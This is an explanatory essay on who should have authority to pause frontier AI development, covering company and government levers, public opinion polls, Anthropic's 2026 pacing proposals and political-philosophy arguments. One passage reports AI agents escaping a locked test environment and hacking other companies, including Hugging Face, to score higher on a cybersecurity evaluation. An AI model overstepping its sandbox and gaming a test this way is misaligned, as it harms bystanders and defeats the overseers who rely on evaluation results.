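# Who should decide on a pause in AI development: governments, companies, and how their policies interact

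## What an AI pause is and who has the power to order one

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary stop or delay in work on AI models. It can apply to training new models, using them inside the company that built them, or releasing them. Most proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who ask for a pause usually want to give safety research time to catch up with what the models can do, or to give governments time to write rules.

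Pacing is a milder demand than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, used the word for slowing the growth of capabilities enough that the work of preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause of AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks the technology can be built safely. Someone who rejects a general pause can still order a particular one. When Amodei published the second essay, on 30 November, he also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

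A company can ordinarily stop its own AI work without asking anyone. Whether it may also set the pace for an industry, or for the public that bears the risk, is a separate question, and many people would leave that decision to governments. But governments have their own policies, and may stop a company from selling a product or press it to drop a limit it wants to keep. So who may decide on a pause, and what happens when a company's policy differs from the government's?

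### What a developer can stop

The first stage of development is training, in which computers in data centres adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Stopping here prevents a more capable model from being created. Anthropic's delay came at this stage. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

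A developer's staff can use a new model before any customer does, and one of its main uses is helping to build the next model. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that engineers at some frontier laboratories say current models write a significant majority of the code for the next generation. At its full extent, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. A pause on internal use slows this process. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

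A pause on release protects the public from misuse while letting the developer continue working with the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies because it judged the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a broad release, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

These stops differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can see whether a product is on sale, but training is harder to observe. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos", in a post covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. Tech Trenches criticized Anthropic's own delay on the same grounds, since nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining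 starts. Any authority that wants to order a stop in training therefore first needs a way to see inside the company.

### Three ways a pause can come about

In a unilateral pause, one company decides to pause only its own work, as Anthropic did with its November delay. In a coordinated pause, several companies agree to stop. Campaigners asked the whole industry to do this in 2023, but antitrust law complicates such a deal because it restricts agreements between competitors. In a mandated pause, a public authority uses its legal powers to order the stop. The US Commerce Department came close to this in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models.

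In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium" if a pause "cannot be enacted quickly", whether because the laboratories refused or because they were slow. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a pause on all AI research and development, or on systems already on the market. The signatories held that decisions about such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is in some tension with asking those leaders to act first. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but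 no laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

Even people who feared AI found the six-month request hard to defend. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an essay on a debate among such people, reports that the organisers could find nobody to argue for the request. Most participants expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so capabilities might jump when training resumed, a problem known as compute overhang. The companies that cared most about safety were also the most likely to comply, so they would lose ground to the rest.

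The alternatives in that debate need very different amounts of authority. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developer waits until just before models become dangerous, then stops and uses its lead over its rivals to do safety research. One company could in principle do this alone, though it could gain more time if its rivals joined. It would have to guess how near the danger is and how large its lead is. A "regulatory" pause lasts until a government has set up an agency to inspect new frontier models, which no company can do. A total stop would need governments to act against countries that stay out. The participants broadly agreed that, for a pause to succeed, governments would ban models above some threshold of computing power, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part.

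### Legitimacy and jurisdiction

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others. It differs from the power to make the decision and from the public's belief that someone has the right to make it. Anthropic has the power to switch off a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and as the model's owner it generally has the right to do so, subject to its contracts. It has no right to order OpenAI to switch off anything, and it would not gain that right even if every voter trusted Anthropic more than Congress.

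A company that wants its rivals to stop can persuade them, try to reach an agreement with them, or ask for a law. Amodei relies partly on persuasion, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. This may work well, but a rival that ignores it breaks no rule, and firms still choose their own practices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company calling for a slower race is currently winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

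A state can claim the right to bind every company within its jurisdiction, meaning the territory, people and activities it may lawfully govern. Elections and legal procedure support that claim, but more strongly for some public bodies than for others. Winter and Bullock write that an agency can update a rule faster than a legislature can, but that people generally regard agencies as less democratically accountable. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading system. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed a second bill to change the $100 million threshold.

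A state's jurisdiction is also limited by its borders. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the debate described in an Astral Codex Ten essay, predicted that developers in pausing countries would secretly train models on hardware abroad, and that the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories in countries without a pause. A ban on chip exports extends a state's reach past its border, because foreign developers need the chips. The essay's author expects this to slow China only until Chinese chips are good enough.

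### The levers on each side

A company's most direct power is control of its computers, which lets it halt a training run or cut off customers at once. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, so it can insist on a pause or overrule one. The company's charter, its founding legal document, sets the purposes the board must serve. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This gives them a stronger justification for a delay that costs money.

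Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards or stops. Its weakness is that the company can rewrite it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous. In 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, it loosened the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

None of these levers works on anyone else's models. A state's levers do, and they work on companies that would rather continue:

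- Statutes. A legislature can forbid an activity or attach conditions to it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The laws that California and New York have passed ask for much less, mainly that developers publish their safety policies.

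- Licences. The developer needs permission before it builds or sells a model, and has to show that the model is safe, much as a drug company does with the US Food and Drug Administration.

- Market bans. An authority keeps a particular product off the market or withdraws it. Amodei's own proposals for legislation include a government power to block models that fail independent safety tests.

- Purchasing. A government is a large customer and can refuse to buy. In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that officials generally reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later suspended it while the lawsuit continued.

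- Export controls. A company needs a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad or gives foreign persons access to them.

- Emergency powers. The Defense Production Act gives the US president special authority over industry for national defence. The Biden administration relied on it for a proposed rule under which the builders of the most advanced models would report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate the burden at one email every few months from about five companies. Some conservatives disputed the legal basis even so, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

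Companies and states can also share the work of regulation. In self-regulation, an industry sets and enforces its own rules. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example, since the company wrote the rule and decides which research is exempt as safety work. In co-regulation, companies write or administer the rules, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. The Californian and New York laws partly follow this model, since they require developers to produce documents similar to those the companies had been publishing voluntarily.

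A safeguard can start as a company's voluntary commitment and later be proposed as a legal requirement. Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. Anthropic voluntarily committed to them in September 2026, and by November Amodei wanted them in legislation. Proposals like this draw accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of this.

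### When the state stops a model and the company objects

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is a good test of these distinctions. Days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a much smaller group. On 12 June the department told the company that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, so the order restricted internal use as well as release. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order was not a general shutdown. Anthropic itself chose to disable both models for every customer to make sure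 that it complied.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that officials feared a jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards on Fable 5. It answered that the method had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure. It wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, and it held that this order met none of those standards. The company questioned the order's legitimacy but did not contest the state's power, and it obeyed the same day.

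The government's authority to issue the order was also in doubt. It published neither the order nor its legal basis. According to Just Security, a legal journal, the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such notices to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, but this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether the rules allow this use, because the department's export bureau has held that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.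 In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after talks with Anthropic. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 became available again only to vetted American organisations. Neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). By then OpenAI had agreed to a similar government request and limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

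## What surveys show about whom the public wants in charge

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, and they tend to doubt that companies will manage it responsibly on their own. But when pollsters let people divide the responsibility, many give a large part of it to companies. Most voters also lack confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly.

A poll in Georgia strongly supports the idea that people expect governments to decide. Researchers at the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters between 7 and 15 October 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). Nearly 70% said the US government should do more to regulate the use of AI, rather than the companies regulating themselves. Among Democrats, 82% said so, as did 61% of Republicans.

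Some people want both government regulation and self-regulation, which the question presented as alternatives. Julie Durham, a Republican who often uses ChatGPT, told the newspaper that regulation has "got to be dual", with both sides accountable. CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults nationally from 16 to 18 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans also want companies and the government to manage AI together. More of them want the government to restrict AI development than to promote it, but very few want AI stopped completely.

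### One answer or several

A Fox News result seems to contradict the Georgia poll. From 12 to 15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose one answer for who should oversee AI, and the tech industry came first. From 15 to 18 May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked another 1,002 voters about each body's responsibility separately, so a voter could assign a great deal of it to several.

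| Body | Fox News, December 2025: should oversee AI | Fox News, May 2026: should have a great deal of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tech industry | 28% | 54% |
| State governments | 26% | 39% |
| Federal government | Congress 24%, president 11% | 51% |
| Nobody, because AI needs no regulation | about 10% | – |

In December, 61% of voters chose Congress, the states or the president, more than twice the industry's share. The industry still came first because those voters were split among the three, so its first place is weak evidence that people want companies in charge. But the 61% might not all prefer any government to the industry, since a voter who chose her state might still prefer the industry to the president.

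The May result is harder to interpret. The industry's lead over the federal government was only three points, within the poll's margin of error. The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous. Some voters may think companies should make the decisions, while others may think companies should answer for the harm their products do. Only the first view bears on who should decide on a pause.

The December poll also shows that people can want slower AI development without wanting the government to control it. Eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach over rapid advancement. Women and voters under 30 were among the most likely to support a slower pace, yet they leaned towards letting the tech industry monitor its own products. Men and voters aged 65 and over were less cautious and preferred oversight by Congress.

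People can support several kinds of control at once, so high support for government regulation doesn't mean they oppose rules that companies make together. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Gallup found majorities for government regulation, for companies working together on shared rules, for independent expert testing and for cooperation between countries. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, reports that 80% of respondents to that survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

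### Standards, a slower pace or a stop

The answers also depend on what the government would do. Setting rules is an ordinary government task, and it has broad support. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 68% of Americans in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

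Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults on the subject again in a four-day online survey that ended on 20 September 2026. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But a body that sets standards may have no power to halt a company's work, so the result doesn't necessarily show support for giving officials that power.

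In the same poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. About a third were unsure or gave no answer. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that four leading American AI companies had endorsed a possible pause the weekend before, and 69% of the poll's respondents said they had followed the news of such calls. A person who called a slowdown good may have been agreeing with those companies or may have wanted the government to compel them to slow down, and the question didn't distinguish between the two.

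The same gap appears in a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. People who think it is developing too quickly may still disagree about the remedy.

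In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. However, respondents could rate only how important this task was for the government, whose role was taken for granted. Those who would rather leave the task to developers had no direct way to say so.

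Support for an outright pause varies with the wording. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter, found that 64% of American adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, according to Public Citizen. A more balanced question drew less support when Public First, polling for Politico, asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries from 13 to 15 September 2026. Respondents chose between pausing, because AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, and continuing, because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue, according to Ukrainian and Romanian reports on the poll, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența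 Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

Mentioning the benefits probably explains part of the difference between 64% and about half, though the polls also differed in date and sample. On these figures, the Public First poll found a plurality for suspending development in most of the six countries, and the British majority is smaller than the margin of error, though Digi24 describes the overall result as a majority. Neither question specified who would impose the pause.

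The polling company Verasight came closest to asking who may order a stop. In its survey of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky AI system, and 89% wanted a mandatory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

This is good evidence that Americans accept a mandated pause in principle. But because the question called the system "risky", Verasight's respondents didn't have to address the hardest part of the decision, which is whose assessment should prevail when the developer thinks the model is safe enough. During those two days, the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force, and the company and the government disagreed about whether the danger justified it.

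### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

Distrust of the industry predates the events of 2026. In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, had YouGov poll 1,001 voters. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* reported that 82% said they didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to do so and 14% did not.

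More recent surveys also found public doubts about companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The question covered all businesses that use AI, so it is only a rough guide to opinion about frontier developers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

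But Americans don't trust their government much more. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had at least some, in a poll of 1,005 voters from 23 to 26 January 2026. The result had changed little since 2023. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

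Some people want a government they distrust to regulate AI, probably because they distinguish between public control and the people who currently exercise it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. In the January Fox News poll, 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident in that ability, far above the average. Yet in Georgia, Democrats were the keenest for the federal government to do more. Many of them presumably want public bodies to make and enforce rules, but don't like what this administration would do with the power.

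Low confidence can also come from two opposite complaints. A voter may fear that officials would regulate AI badly, which is a reason to withhold the power to order a pause, or be angry that they hardly regulate it at all, which is a reason to use that power. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, made the second complaint, objecting that officials let AI companies "do whatever they want". In an October 2026 survey of more than 2,500 Americans for the Washington Post and ABC, most Republicans and most Democrats said that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the poll.

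The government is also a customer of the companies it would regulate. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that 81% of American voters considered it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The same voters disapproved of every government use of AI that the pollsters tested, including in law enforcement and immigration. So a person can want elected leaders to restrain AI companies and still worry about how the government would use the models.

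The large majorities for outside testing suggest one way round this distrust, which is to let experts who work for neither side make the technical judgements. But people would have to agree on who counts as independent. Olson reports that critics of the industry already object to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Independent experts might also have no authority to stop a model they judged dangerous, so someone would still need to act on their findings.

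### Opinion outside the United States

The United States is unusual in combining strong demand for regulation with weak trust in the regulator. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%, with 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. An argument that governments should decide because the public trusts them would be much stronger in Singapore than in the United States. However, public trust doesn't show that a government would judge the risk well, and people in some countries may hesitate to criticise the authorities to a pollster.

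European opinion on bans and pauses is less clear. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, a commentary on a survey in nine countries, concludes that people want "rules, not bans". The Public First poll found that about half of respondents in four European countries favoured a pause. These findings are compatible if people see a pause as temporary and a ban as permanent, but a government acting on them would need to know how long a pause its voters had in mind.

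No single government can bind developers everywhere, so it also matters whether people would accept a pause that other countries ignored. Digi24 reports that in several of the six countries, a majority would accept falling behind if this meant a safer and more responsible approach. Irtafax reports that 44% of Trump voters supported a pause and 40% opposed one, but nearly half said the United States must not fall behind other countries, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

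Americans generally feel the same tension over competition with China. Most people CBS News surveyed in September thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also wanted development to slow down. In the same week, when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

An international agreement could in theory satisfy both wishes, since a rival that has also slowed down can't pull ahead. But Americans were almost evenly split in the May Fox News poll, with 51% wanting the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanting it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

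### The questions still to ask

In surveys, most Americans reject self-regulation as the only control on AI, and a large majority would let the federal government block a system it knew to be risky. These results don't show that people want companies to wait for the government, since someone who wants federal safety standards may still expect OpenAI to halt a dangerous training run immediately, without seeking approval.

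None of the survey questions described here covered that situation, in which a company sees a danger and no authority has acted. They also did not cover whether a government should be able to make a company drop a limit it wants to keep, or whether rival companies should be allowed to agree on a pause among themselves. The questions about pausing did not distinguish between training a model and releasing it, though a voter might want officials to control one and the developer to decide the other.

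Pollsters could test some of this by randomly splitting one sample, asking half to choose the one body that should order a pause and the other half to rate each body separately. The two Fox News polls resemble such an experiment, but they were five months apart and worded differently, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference in their results comes from the question format.

Few people have had reason to consider who should have the authority to stop a training run, so they may also need more information before they answer. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters cared about, in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. The same voters thought the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry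 had campaigned against, commissioned the poll. "The public" is an easy answer to agree with, because respondents don't have to choose between Congress, an agency, the president and a referendum.

In its questionnaire on AI, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland gives people background information and arguments for and against each policy before asking for their views, a method that would suit this subject better. On a pause, those arguments would have to include the case for letting a company act first and the case against trusting the government in office at the time.

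## The 2026 call to slow AI and the dispute over who may set the pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signatures at 1,324.

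The open letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. They wrote that the world had no such tools, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and stressed that it concerned only preparations for later coordination.

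A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment. They hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he had also talked with the White House about tools that would preserve the government's option to pace AI later.

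The government they turned to had already restricted Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, "with few rules or transparency", as Fortune (2026) noted.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for pacing AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

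He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and he believed an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

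His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.

2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought this would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

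3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

A company can take the first step alone, but governments have to help with the second and carry out the third. Amodei also wrote, in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, that the most effective way to pace AI is to regulate all US frontier companies. So he didn't claim that Anthropic should set the pace instead of the state. The dispute that followed was largely about whether the state should set the pace at all, and whether anyone should trust a company's plan.

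### The replies

Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details "need working through", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

These endorsements committed the three men to little. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, observed in a column for The New Indian Express that none of them named a rate of progress. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is hard to see what Hassabis's support changed, though the releases don't prove that Google ignored the call, since nobody had defined a slower pace.

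President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that people were warning of things that "won't happen", although he accepted that guardrails were possible (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). He considered the industry already regulated (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

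Other officials told the companies to act on their own. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on Fox News on 20 September that a company that really believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop without being forced. He added that the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Business Insider report, reports his remarks. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, had already dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were after regulatory capture or an election stunt.

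Critics of the industry attacked the plan from the opposite side. Karpf granted that Amodei was sincere but argued that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, welcomed the call for a slower pace. But she argued that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to judge its risks or decide how much risk society should accept. She thought people would be less suspicious of the call if it came from a government.

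Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and exclude the country from global AI governance. The accusation has some basis because, as Sinha points out, Amodei wanted the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China, partly through chip controls.

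### What a company may decide alone

Kratsios is right about a company's own work, and a developer that sees a danger has no reason to wait for an election before it stops. The belief that governments should decide on pauses can do harm if a company uses it as an excuse to continue.

But the letter's signatories were worried about what happens after one company stops. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that developers who can't make their products safe should "step aside for people who can do that". The people who take over may be no better at making them safe. In the same interview, he opposed a national pause because China would race ahead. A single American laboratory could make the same argument about its American rivals.

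The economist Milton Friedman thought executives should not make such sacrifices at all. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued that an executive works for the shareholders and owes them as much profit as law and ethical custom allow. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires spends other people's money on a public aim. In effect he levies a tax and decides how to spend it, which are tasks for government, so he has made himself a civil servant without going through any political process.

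Friedman also rejected on principle the reply that some problems are too urgent to leave to slow politics. He argued that people who make it have failed to persuade a majority and are trying to get their way undemocratically. On this view, Trump's refusal did not entitle Amodei to spend shareholders' money on a delay.

Friedman's argument allows some pauses. A delay can serve the shareholders, for example by preventing the theft of a model or a lawsuit from a company that the model has hacked. Executives must also obey the law, which already prohibits breaking into other people's computers. Friedman also accepted that owners can set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. Anthropic's shareholders bought into a public benefit corporation, so they have at least partly agreed to this kind of spending.

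The remaining case is a delay that costs shareholders money and reduces a small chance of catastrophe that no law covers. Friedman would probably have treated it like the extra pollution control. Yet he relied on the law to stop companies from harming strangers, so his argument against voluntary pauses is much weaker where legislators haven't dealt with the danger. His essay doesn't imply that the state should order a pause either, and if Congress does nothing, an executive who follows Friedman would keep training models.

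### The people who bear the risk

Hugging Face was a bystander in OpenAI's evaluation. A customer who distrusts a product can buy another one, but that doesn't protect a bystander whom the product attacks. Sinha calls this an externality, a harm to people who took no part in the transaction. A court can make the company pay for the damage, but only afterwards, and nobody can insure against a catastrophe. So the people at risk seem entitled to a say before the model is built.

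Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. In an example from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), four men propose to the same woman, and her choice will matter greatly to each of them, but none of them gets a vote. AI is different because people have a right not to be put in serious danger without good reason, whereas the suitors have no right to the marriage. The public's claim to a say therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, and a company that releases a slightly better translation tool doesn't owe the public a vote.

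A model that could damage the whole internet would put people everywhere at risk. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin concluded that if everyone a decision might affect should have a vote on it, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. That is impractical, but it exposes a weakness in the case for letting national governments decide. An American president answers to American voters, and a farmer in Kenya whose bank goes offline has no more influence over the Commerce Department than over Anthropic.

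Foreign governments may also have different interests. Sinha, writing from India, which he places third in the race, warns that every measure for slowing China would slow other countries too. An international body would represent more of the people at risk, and the employees' letter suggested moving toward one. However, The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) objects that the US Constitution does not bind foreign governments, and that a multinational regime could restrict what AI systems may say. An agreement limited to training and security would largely avoid this problem because it would not need to regulate speech.

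Because the public is exposed to the risks of AI, developers need to answer to someone outside the company. A court, an independent safety board or a legislature could each do this. This doesn't give the US government the right to decide for the rest of the world, though it has a better claim than Anthropic because it represents at least some of the people at risk.

### Judging one's own case

Karpf and Ramos raise an old objection in political philosophy. John Locke wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that self-love makes people partial when they judge their own cases, and that civil government is the proper remedy. An honest judge can still be partial, so Karpf can believe in Amodei's conscience and distrust his plan. Karpf notes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the public share sale Anthropic is preparing.

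A developer may underrate a danger because it wants to sell its model, or overrate one because a general slowdown would protect its lead. The Blaze cites GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI declined to release that language model in full in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear of fake news and spam. Sinha has a related worry about the philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that people should act on the worse forecast when the stakes are irreversible. Under that rule, a forecast of a large enough disaster justifies any pause, and the party asking for the pause supplies the forecast.

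A company's bias matters least when it stops its own work at its own expense. If it has overrated the danger, it bears most of the loss, though its customers lose something too. Its judgement deserves much more suspicion when it declares its own model safe or asks for limits on everyone.

Governments have interests of their own. On 29 September, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI and described a race with China in which there is no second place, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A president who wants to win that race has much the same reason as a company to underrate the risks.

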